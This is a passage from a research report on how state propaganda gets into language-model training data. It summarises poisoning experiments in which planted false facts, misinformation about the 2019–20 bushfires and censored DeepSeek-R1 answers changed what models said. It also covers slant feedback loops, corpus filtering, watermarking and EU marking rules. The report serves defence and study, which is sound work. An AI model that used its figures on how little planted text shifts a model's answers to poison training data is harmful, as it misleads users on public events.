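A model learns from everything in its corpus about a subject, so the number of planted pages can't fully explain what it says. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the balance of true and false passages. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters and trained them further only on passages about 52 well-known facts. Some passages stated the fact correctly, while others gave a plausible falsehood, such as that the capital of France is Marseille. The passages imitated news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of writing.

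The team then asked about the facts in ten formats, including direct questions, yes-or-no questions and sentences to complete. The share of false answers rose with the share of false passages:

| Passages that were false | Answers that gave the falsehood |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but its detailed results show a much smaller effect at 50%. Most of the change came from models giving the false answer instead of the true one, and the share of unclear answers stayed fairly steady.

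The whole run used roughly 12 million tokens, so the 10% setting included about 1.2 million tokens of false text, or 24,000 for each fact. In a data void, state claims could easily make up 10% or even 90% of the pages about an event. The models in this experiment had learned the true facts in their original pretraining, so it might take less text to teach them a false account of an event they had never encountered. On the other hand, Churina and colleagues didn't give the models assistant training afterward.

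Consistent falsehoods seem to compete with the truth better than scattered errors do, so the amount of competing text isn't all that matters. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would assign the right answer a probability of 50%. When the wrong answers came from random mistakes, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the right answer 59%. When they all followed one false rule, it assigned the right answer 49%, so it had no preference for the truth. Models a third of that size or smaller showed no preference for the truth in either case.

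One kind of false rule did lose out to the truth, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why. Arithmetic is also very different from politics. But if the result holds for news, a centrally scripted story has an advantage over an equal number of contradictory rumors.

### Repetition, wording and timing

Repeating the same text helps a model learn from it only up to a point. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that performance improved for about 20 exposures and then fell sharply because the model *overfitted*, meaning it learned the particular text too closely to apply its content elsewhere. With paraphrases, performance improved until about 40 exposures.

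This advantage of paraphrases over exact copies depended on the batch size, the number of text samples that a model processes before each update to its weights. At a batch size of 256, exact copies did almost as well as paraphrases, probably because the unrelated text in larger batches limits overfitting. The larger models recalled the facts themselves better from exact copies at that size. Since developers usually pretrain with very large batches, varied wording may matter less in practice than in small experiments.

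Varied wording seems to make a claim last longer. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked newly added facts in partly trained versions of OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series. The models gradually forgot the facts as training continued on other text, but more slowly if they had seen paraphrases instead of identical copies.

Forgetting would also help explain why text seen late in training tends to affect models more, a tendency Waight and colleagues acknowledged when discussing their 6,400-article experiment. Experiments like that of Churina and colleagues, which add false text to a finished model, therefore probably overstate the effect the same text would have if it were scattered through pretraining.

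### A false account of real bushfires

The experiment closest to a state narrative used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and only 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed with other text. The passages made up about 4,500 of the 256,000 tokens, or 1.76%. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text.

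They then gave the models 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. With three training runs for each kind of text, this produced 36 answers per condition:

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---:|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 requests didn't mention arson, yet they accounted for 13 of the 15 false answers. A user could therefore get the arson story without asking about it. The three runs on misleading posts gave 2, 5 and 8 false answers out of 12, so the exact rate is uncertain.

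Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Another said that police had arrested 13 people for arson. An auditor who searched for the false number would have missed eight of the 15.

A second experiment tested the number and the description separately. The team wrote passages that gave the count as either 24 or 183 and described the people either as charged over deliberately lit fires or as arrested for arson. After passages with the arson wording, 7 of 12 answers asserted arson arrests when the passages gave the correct count of 24, and 8 of 12 did when they gave the false count of 183. After passages with the accurate wording, no answers did, with either count. The slanted wording was enough to teach the slanted account even with an accurate figure, so checking the figures in a state media article would not detect the problem.

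The bushfire result shows that training a model on a very small, concentrated set of passages after pretraining can change its account of an event. It doesn't show that 100 passages would have the same effect mixed in with trillions of tokens. The experiment also didn't test whether the changed account would survive later assistant training.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) provides evidence on broader political slant. It trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, and had them debate simulated users. The original model and the Wikipedia copy more readily adopted the positions of left-wing users, while the Grokipedia copy more readily adopted those of right-wing users. The two copies differed only in the political text they were trained on, so that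 text must have caused the difference between them. The experiment measured how a model responds to people's opinions, not how it describes events.

### What a direct question misses

A model can give a planted answer to a direct question without using it consistently elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models, with 500 million to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each of several countries. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time.

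The team then tested the models with a guessing game. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. With the poisoned models' answers, the rule chose the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with answers from models trained on true statements, but it also chose other wrong cities more often. Asking the models directly had overstated how consistently they used the planted falsehood and missed some of the damage it caused.

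Four of the eight models had already been through assistant training, which shows that this training doesn't stop a model from learning falsehoods later. But models usually learn falsehoods before assistant training, and this result doesn't show how the training affects those.

The same study tested two ways of removing the planted capitals. Further training on text that didn't mention the affected countries failed, and answers naming the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements worked much better on direct questions, where the corrected models preferred the real capital at least 96% of the time.

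The game results depended on how the team had planted the falsehoods. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text, the corrected models chose the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never trained on the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same correction. When the training text had included both true and false statements, as the web often would, the corrected models scored 82.7%. A developer who finds a planted claim may therefore be able to repair much of the damage without the full retraining that DFRLab considers necessary, but would need to test more than the corrected answer.

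## Whether a political slant grows or fades when models learn from models

A model that has learned a government's account of an event can pass it on when its answers end up in a later model's training data. The slant could then grow from one model to the next, level off or fade. Experiments have produced all three outcomes, but they used small models and differed in how they generated text and how much human writing they kept in the training data.

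### A simple model of the feedback

The following calculation is an illustration, not a description of any real corpus. Suppose that human text has an average slant of h on some scale, and that output from the latest model makes up a share r of the text in each round of training. Each model reproduces the average slant of its training text and adds a slant of its own, b. If sₜ is the slant of the training text in round t, then:

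sₜ₊₁ = (1 − r) × h + r × (sₜ + b)

The slant stops changing when it reaches:

s = h + rb / (1 − r)

A government can also push on the text from outside, for example by publishing enough articles to shift its slant by a fixed amount in every round. Feedback multiplies the effect of a constant push by 1/(1 − r). If b and the push are each one unit on the scale, the results are:

| Share of text from the latest model | Slant that the models add to the training text | Effect of the outside push |
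|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 35% | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 5.00 |

Bestvater and colleagues found that 35% of dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release were machine-written. If training data contains the same share, a constant push toward a political slant has about 1.5 times the effect it would have if models did not learn from other models' text. About 96% of that effect is present after three rounds of training. The slant would grow without limit only if the training data contained no human text.

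The calculation assumes that r and b never change, that models' output doesn't affect how people write, and that the answers people post are a fair sample of what models write. It also applies the 35% to the whole training text, although that figure covers only new pages and corpora contain many years of older ones. Keeping the old text slows the change but doesn't alter the end point, as long as new text keeps arriving in the same proportions. The weakest assumption is that b is constant, because a model might strengthen or weaken a slant already present in the text.

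### Best guesses and samples

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a more general limit. In their setting, a dataset keeps all its old examples, and each round adds m new ones from people and k from the latest model. If the bias of a model's output never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, it can't end up further from the bias of the human data than:

δ × (m + k) / m

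Since the model's share of the new data is r = k/(m + k), this limit equals δ/(1 − r), which contains the same multiplier as the simple calculation. The proof assumes that people keep giving models the same kinds of input and that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does.

The size of δ depends on how a model picks its answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". A model that *samples* gives each answer as often as it occurs in the training data, so it labels two thirds of the photographs "nurse" and leaves the balance unchanged. A chatbot that names the same cause whenever someone asks why a dam burst behaves more like the first model.

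They found a similar difference with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Over 13 rounds, the model completed sentences and supplied 80% of the new training text. They used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. The average per text rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, but from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which is closer to best guessing. The rise with beam search was more than the theorem had predicted.

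Toxic language stayed at 14.5% of outputs with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, even though 23% of the human text was toxic. Feedback can therefore strengthen a model's tendency to tone down its training text as well as its tendency to exaggerate it.

Feedback can also push different topics in opposite directions. In an image-labeling experiment, Taori and Hashimoto chose activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labeled 90% of the people in those activities as women. After 16 rounds, the figure rose to 97% when models labeled most of the new images and 95% when they labeled half. Activities dominated by men became more male. By analogy, Chinese text could drift toward Beijing's account of Taiwan while English text drifts away from it, although nobody has tested this.

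### A slant that grew in American news

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested political slant directly in *Bias Amplification*. They started with 1,518 American news articles, a third each from outlets that the website AllSides rates left, center and right. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the articles and had it continue each 64-token block, always choosing the most likely next token. They then trained the same model further on its own output and repeated the process for ten rounds. A classifier labeled each generated article left, center or right.

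The share of articles labeled right rose from 53.7% to a peak of 67.6%, although only a third of the human articles came from right-leaning outlets. GPT-2 therefore added a slant that the human articles as a whole didn't have.

One chain began with an NBC News article on why Donald Trump could hardly retreat on immigration. The first model wrote "illegal immigrants" where the article had "undocumented immigrants". By the fourth round, the text described the president as "a man of action", but it also repeated itself and attributed a ban on refugees and travelers to Barack Obama. By the tenth, it was close to gibberish. The classifier was trained on human articles and may not label such damaged text reliably, so the figures for later rounds deserve less weight.

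Keeping human text made a large difference. When the team included a random 10% of the real articles in every round, the output stayed readable, and 41.9% of it leaned right after ten rounds. When they instead kept all the earlier training data, the figure was 42.7%. The October 2024 version of the paper concluded that both methods were effective against the growing slant and model collapse.

A later version added an experiment in which all 1,518 articles came from center outlets. Keeping 10% of them in each round prevented collapse, but the center share of the output still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The published version, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), concludes that bias still grows even when developers prevent collapse.

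The center experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The human articles all came from center outlets, so the rise moved the model's output closer to them, not past them. If a tenth of the training mix were always center articles, a model that copied the mix exactly and added no slant would still go from 72.9% to about 91% in ten rounds.

The experiment illustrates a limit that Wang and colleagues point out, which is that keeping biased human text reinforces its bias. If most of what people have written about the dam in Karvenia comes from the government, a developer who preserves human writing will also preserve the sabotage story.

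The team also found evidence inside the model that slant and collapse are separate problems. Across 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, the weights of 3,243 neurons correlated with the model's political slant, and those of 1,033 correlated with the quality of its text. The two groups shared 389 neurons. Two unrelated groups of these sizes, drawn from the 9,216 neurons the team examined, would share about 364 by chance. This fits separate mechanisms, but the correlations don't establish what causes either problem.

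### Slants that shrank in senators' tweets

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, got quite different results with tweets by US senators. They sorted the tweets by political lean and built five collections, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on a sample of all the tweets collected so far, then added the model's tweets and newly sampled human ones to the pool. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the political lean of the output.

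Strong left and right slants both shrank. A moderate left slant grew, while a moderate right slant turned into a left one. Neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones, and the share of mildly partisan tweets hardly changed.

A small change to the simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose that each model, instead of adding a fixed slant, moves the slant of its training text halfway toward a position it favors. Put that position slightly left of center, at −1, and let model output make up half of each round's text. The slant then settles at (2h − 1)/3:

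| Slant of human text | Slant the training text settles at | Effect |
|---:|---:|---|
| −4 (strong left) | −3 | Shrinks |
| −0.5 (moderate left) | −0.67 | Grows |
| +0.25 (moderate right) | −0.17 | Reverses |
| +4 (strong right) | +2.33 | Shrinks |

The idea that models drift toward a favored position is a guess that fits the results, but Kovač and colleagues didn't measure such a position. If the guess is right, what happens to a state narrative depends on how far it is from where models tend to settle. A crude slogan might fade over generations of models while a milder version of the same story survives.

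### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the models probably explain some of the disagreement. GPT-2 drifted right when it started from balanced news, while the newer models seem to have drifted toward a position slightly left of center, so neither direction holds for all language models.

The training also differed. Wang and colleagues kept training the same GPT-2 model, so changes accumulated from round to round, and in the main experiment they used no human text after the start. Kovač and colleagues began each generation with a fresh model and kept adding human tweets. When Wang and colleagues kept some human articles, the rightward slant was much smaller, so the studies conflict less than their main results suggest. GPT-2 also chose the most likely token at every step, and Taori and Hashimoto's work suggests that models that always give their best guess are the least stable.

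The two studies also measured slant differently. Wang and colleagues counted how many articles fell on each side, while Kovač and colleagues averaged how far the tweets leaned. If a model made every article milder but moved a few from center to right, the count would show the slant growing, while the average might show it shrinking.

Both studies used base models, whereas the machine-written text people publish comes mostly from assistants trained to follow instructions. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) compared the political slant of human-written and generated articles and found a consistent slant in instruction-trained models but not in base models. Each round of training could therefore add a larger, or at least more uniform, slant on the real web than it did in the two studies.

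Kovač and colleagues also tested whether changes in one part of the web spread to others. They trained models on 200 mixtures of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, then looked for features of the human text that predicted a loss of quality or variety in the output. Of 21 statistically significant links, only three crossed from one kind of site to another. With 72 possible links between different kinds of site and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about four.

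This is good evidence that a decline in the quality of tweets doesn't necessarily worsen a model's encyclopedia entries, but the test didn't cover political lean or factual claims. A claim can spread from one genre to another more easily than a style can. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, for example, a false story from Facebook posts appeared in answers to requests for summaries and public briefings.

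### Gender bias under two kinds of feedback

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a social bias, not a political one. They trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the next round's training text. In the *recursive* regime, each round continued training the previous round's model. In the *iterative* regime, each round started again from the same original model and used the previous round's model only to write the training text.

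The team reports that gender bias grew under both regimes, so the growth doesn't depend on updating the same model's weights round after round. Biased text is enough to pass the bias to a fresh model. The team mainly measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified a person's profession from their biography.

In the recursive regime, the results when the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies were:

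| Round | Gender gap | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 |

The gap widened in the first round, while the knowledge score barely moved. A developer who checked only general ability at that point would have missed the increase in bias. The knowledge score fell sharply later.

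Perplexity improved throughout, from 16.1 to 10.6, but the team measured it on each round's own training text, which was probably becoming more predictable. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the models were getting better.

When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the knowledge score was 24.6, about what guessing would score on a four-option test, and the model identified professions less accurately. A shrinking bias can therefore mean a model is forgetting how to do the task. In another test, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences showed no steady trend in either version.

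### What people choose to post

People post the answers they like, but the simple calculation treats posted answers as a fair sample of model output. Suppose a chatbot offers two drafts about the dam in Karvenia, and when the drafts disagree, users are twice as likely to post the one that blames saboteurs. If the chatbot blames saboteurs in half of its drafts, 58% of the posted drafts will blame them. If a second model learned only from those posts and users chose in the same way, 66% of its posted drafts would blame saboteurs. All of the growth comes from the users' choices, because the second model adds no slant.

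Earlier theoretical work found that this kind of selection gradually steers a single model toward what people prefer. On the web, models also train on one another's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyzed two models that do so in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, and proved that both settle at a stable point if enough of the training data in each round is real.

They also found that using more human-selected output to train one model can leave it further from its own users' preferences, because the change affects the other model, whose output then feeds back into the first. The proofs rely on simplifying assumptions about training, but the researchers saw the same kind of reversal in experiments. A company that corrects its own model's slant may therefore get less lasting benefit than it expects if other companies' models keep adding text with a different slant to the web.

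### Errors that return in generated news

A false claim can also survive while the text around it becomes more cautious. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four current models write short news articles from conflicting accounts of 12 facts. In every round, the models received six items with a false account and two with the correct one. From the third round on, one group also received two articles from the previous round, while a comparison group received more outside material instead.

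By the fifth round, the returned articles had made the false claims more complete but reduced explicit support for them. With 96 articles in each group, the counts were:

| Content of the final articles | Outside material only | With returned articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Complete false claim, not rejected | 70 | 74 |
| Explicit endorsement of the claim | 22 | 14 |
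| Explicit rejection of the claim | 15 | 18 |
| Adoption of the correct account | 25 | 22 |

One false claim placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington. Without returned articles, six of the eight final articles gave Houston as the location without rejecting it, and two endorsed it. With returned articles, all eight gave Houston without rejecting it, but none endorsed it. The writers attributed the location to others, in phrases such as "most community posts", which kept the false detail available to the next writer.

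Most of the increase comes from Kimi-K2.6, which accounts for six of the seven additional articles with a complete false claim. The other three models barely changed. The comparison group was also already close to the maximum, because most of the supplied accounts were false. The drop in endorsement was somewhat broader. Endorsements fell in three of the four models, but DeepSeek's rose from three to six.

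Liu then removed the false details from some of the returned articles, but the next articles contained them about as often as before. The writers could still find these details in the outside material, so cleaning up generated pages may do little while the original sources remain online.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of rereading text, as in live search, rather than retraining on it. It matters for training because a later crawl could collect articles like these. Liu didn't test whether a model trained on "most posts place the event in Houston" would go on to state Houston as fact.

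### From DeepSeek to models trained on its output

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 provides a measured case of political slant passing from one model to another through generated text. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on sensitive Chinese topics that R1 wouldn't answer properly, after removing any that three American models had flagged as harmful. R1 refused only 2.7% of the prompts outright and gave a stock pro-government answer to the rest, for example that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times".

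DeepSeek had already used about 800,000 samples to train six smaller models to imitate R1, a process called *distillation*. These models gave refusals or stock answers to only 0.15% to 0.30% of the same prompts. Training on a censored model's output therefore doesn't automatically pass on the censorship. One likely reason is that the samples contained few questions on sensitive topics, but Naseh and colleagues did not determine the cause.

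They then added some of R1's answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 distillation examples and used it to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With 30 added answers, the new model gave censored responses to 191 of 200 Taiwan questions that it hadn't seen in training. The behavior also spread to other sensitive topics. Scores on math and science tests hardly fell, so those tests wouldn't have alerted a developer to the change.

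Uniform wording made the transfer easier. Ten randomly chosen stock answers produced censorship on 82% of the test questions, while ten copies of one standard refusal, attached to different questions, produced it on 98.5%. Waight and colleagues expect consistent wording to give state media a similar advantage.

The experiment shows that a slant can pass through generated text, but its conditions made this more likely. The added answers made up about 3% of a tiny dataset, training ended with five passes over them, and the test used the same question-and-answer format. R1's answers on public web pages would be a far smaller part of a pretraining corpus, and later assistant training could weaken their effect. A Chinese-made model may also have learned these answers more readily than a Western one would.

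The slant in R1's ordinary output depends heavily on language. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found propaganda in one of 1,200 English answers, compared with two of 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Naseh and colleagues found much more in English because they kept only prompts that triggered propaganda. In Chinese, R1 produced about 1.5 times as many propagandistic answers as the OpenAI model, most often on international relations. A Chinese-language answer about Taiwan posted online is therefore much more likely to repeat the Chinese government's account than an English solution to a math problem.

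## Whether filtering and records of origin can break the loop

Developers can remove a government's pages from a corpus before training, look for signs that a model wrote a page, or correct a model that has already learned a claim. Lawmakers can require companies to disclose their training sources and mark their models' output. Each measure acts on only part of the loop, so a state narrative that gets past one of them can still reach a later model.

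### Removing sources and subjects

The Latvian language technology company Tilde has described in unusual detail how it filtered propaganda out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) presents a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, trained on 2 trillion tokens, mostly from existing web collections such as CulturaX and FineWeb2. As far as Bergmanis and colleagues know, nobody had filtered training data for state propaganda in this way before.

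They first filtered by web address in every language, reviewing the 300 most frequent domains in each and removing sites on public and custom blocklists. These lists covered Russian outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network.

The remaining Russian text contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The team therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that infers topics from words that often occur together. They deleted the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

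They deleted whole subjects because of Russian law. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine face up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 effectively criminalizes public support for LGBT rights. Private Russian websites are therefore also likely to repeat the state's view or avoid these subjects, so blocking state outlets doesn't solve the problem. The same problem may explain why ordinary Chinese web text made Llama more favorable to Beijing in Waight and colleagues' experiment.

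But the method groups documents by vocabulary, not by the position they take. An exiled Russian newspaper's investigation of the Bucha massacre probably falls into the same group as an article denying it. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. The final corpus has 77.5 billion Russian tokens, so if the deleted documents were average in length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, more than the corpus has in Macedonian.

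The team gave only Russian this treatment, reasoning that people can express a variety of views where the other languages' text comes from. That reasoning is hard to defend for Turkish, one of the 34 languages.

Nobody knows whether the filtering changed the model's answers. Training a second model without the filtering for comparison would have cost too much. The team also hasn't tested the model for political bias, partly because most of its languages have no suitable test, and warns that it may still produce Russian propaganda. The model did well on tests of grammar and reading comprehension, which suggests at most that the filtering did little harm to its general language ability.

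Filtering by web address takes little computing time. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents against a list of 306 Pravda domains in 1,482 CPU hours, or about a day on a 64-core server. DFRLab recommends this kind of audit, especially for smaller developers and those who build open models, because they rely most on public crawls.

An address filter catches only what a known publisher posts on its own sites. In CulturaX, most of the documents matching Chinese state text came from other sites. The filter would also miss the travel writer's page about the dam in Karvenia. A topic filter might catch that page, but it would delete any independent report on the skipped repairs too.

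### Removing machine-written text

A developer could instead filter out the travel page because a chatbot wrote it. This targets the return of model output to training data, and even a mediocre detector would weaken the feedback. Suppose 350 of 1,000 new pages are machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. Visokay and colleagues' main detector caught 72% of machine-written text on an English benchmark and 36% on a non-English one, and the table applies each rate to these pages. The last column shows how much feedback would then multiply a constant outside push toward a slant, using the earlier formula 1/(1 − r), where r is the machine-written share.

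| Filter | Machine-written pages left | Human-written pages left | Machine-written share | Effect of an outside push |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 350 | 650 | 35% | 1.54 |
| Catches 36% | 224 | 644 | 26% | 1.35 |
| Catches 72% | 98 | 644 | 13% | 1.15 |

The filter reduces the amplification but not the push itself, because articles that people at a state news agency wrote would mostly pass.

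Wrong flags do the most damage in small languages. A developer who loses a good English page can use another one, but Tilde had only 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian and already had to repeat them more than twice. For Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, it had about 10 million. The error rate may also be much higher than 1% outside English, as it was on Visokay and colleagues' bilingual pages.

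Filters may be especially likely to remove text by people who write in a second language. Some detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and a writer with a limited vocabulary is likely to use common words and set phrases. Many such writers also ask a chatbot to correct or translate their text. A filter could therefore delete a witness's account of a bombing because the witness needed help with English.

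### Records of sources and dates

Developers would not have to guess who wrote a text if it came with a reliable record of its origin. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, audits public training datasets to document their sources and licenses. Such audits are easier when a dataset comes from a few known sources.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, books and encyclopedias. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which are now very old. These results show that developers can build a usable model without an indiscriminate web crawl, but they don't show that developers could build a leading model this way.

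A license also doesn't show whether a text is accurate. Requiring open licenses could favor official accounts, because US federal government works are in the public domain, while most newspapers reserve their rights.

Developers can also use the date when an archive copied a page. Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2022 contain very little chatbot output, so developers can keep them as a stable base of human writing. Old snapshots can help show which of two similar pages came first. For example, the Social Design Agency planned to publish lightly edited copies of German Wikipedia articles. A developer who kept only the earliest archived page from each group of near-duplicates would usually keep the Wikipedia original.

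However, old archives also contain state narratives. Outlets labeled as state-controlled supplied a larger share of English pages in 2017 than in 2025. The old archives have nothing about later events, including Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Some programs add a record to the metadata of the files they create, with a cryptographic signature that lets others check who issued it. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, though adoption was uneven.

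C2PA does little to record where training text came from. Plain text can't carry metadata, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes, and a developer who extracts the words from a signed PDF may well discard the file's metadata. A signature also doesn't show that a text is true, since a state news agency can sign its own files.

### How a text watermark works

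A *watermark* records a text's origin in its choice of words. A language model often has several acceptable next words and picks one at random, in proportion to their probabilities. As Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains, the watermarked model makes this choice using numbers computed from a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of ordinary random numbers. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can repeat the computation and check whether the words fit the numbers. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

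A simplified scheme shows how the test works. Suppose the key marks each possible next word with a 0 or a 1, as if by coin flip, and the marks depend on the four preceding words. The model draws two candidate words and keeps one marked 1 if there is one. When the candidates are different words, it ends up with a 1 three quarters of the time. In text written without the key, about half of the words have a 1. For a text of n words, the test score is:

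z = (share of 1s − 0.5) × 2√n

The score is the number of standard deviations above what chance would produce. If the model has a real choice for half of its words, the expected scores are:

| Text | Share of 1s | z for 200 words | z for 1,000 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As the model wrote it | 62.5% | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| After someone replaces one word in five | 54.1% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| After another tool rewrites or translates it | 50% | 0 | 0 |

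About one human-written text in 5,000 would reach the first score, 3.5, by chance, a much lower error rate than that of ordinary detectors. About one in eight would reach 1.2. Replacing one word in five lowers the score so much because each mark also depends on the four words before it, and only a third of the five-word runs remain unchanged. These numbers describe the simplified scheme, but Claude's actual watermark has the same weaknesses. Anthropic expects a watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and says that short texts are hard to test.

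Factual passages also carry less of the watermark, because often only one word is correct. A military bulletin full of place names and figures might therefore be harder to identify as machine-written than an opinion piece of the same length. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose watermark may be unreliable when a user changes the temperature or similar settings.

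Propagandists can avoid all of this by running an open model without a watermark on their own hardware. The first draft of an EU code on marking suggested building marks into the weights of open models during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The human rights group WITNESS (2026) later urged the drafters to keep that measure. Even if developers adopted it, propagandists could keep using the unmarked models they had already downloaded.

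Each company's watermark key identifies only its own models' text, which makes it hard for developers to filter machine-written text out of a crawl. Anthropic offers its detector to approved groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Vappingo reports that Google's public tool doesn't check pasted text and that OpenAI began a phased EU rollout of its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* notes that the EU code sets a deadline of February 2, 2027 for making detectors interoperable.

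A detected watermark shows that a model processed a text, but the content may have come from a person. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could mark their releases as AI by using Claude to tidy or translate them. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but confirms that Claude's translations carry it. If a Ukrainian newspaper used Claude to translate its reporting into English, a filter based on watermarks could delete the translation and keep a human-written RT article on the same event.

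### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable format. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and older ones had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reports that the second deadline passed without further delay. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

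A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the law. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The law applies to companies that serve the EU market even if they don't sign, but it would be difficult to enforce against an anonymous operator with a private server.

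The code generally calls for at least two marking methods, because its drafters found no single method reliable enough. For plain text, though, marking has to rely mostly on the watermark. Companies could also log their models' output and compare suspect text with it later, but the final code makes logging optional, according to the law firm Freshfields. Texts under 200 tokens need no watermark. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, puts that at about 150 words, so a short machine-written post or comment can legally go unmarked.

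Text generated before August 2, 2026 doesn't need a mark either, so most of the machine-written pages already online will stay unmarked. The law also doesn't require developers to remove marked pages from their training data.

Publishers have a separate duty to label machine-written text on matters of public interest. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, the duty doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. A state news agency could therefore publish machine-written bulletins without a label if an editor reviewed them and the agency took legal responsibility, although the company providing the model would still have to mark its output. Neither duty covers propaganda written by people.

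The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to ComplianceHub, the rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is too general to help someone looking for state media. Bergmanis and colleagues disclose much more, including their source datasets, filters and deleted topics.

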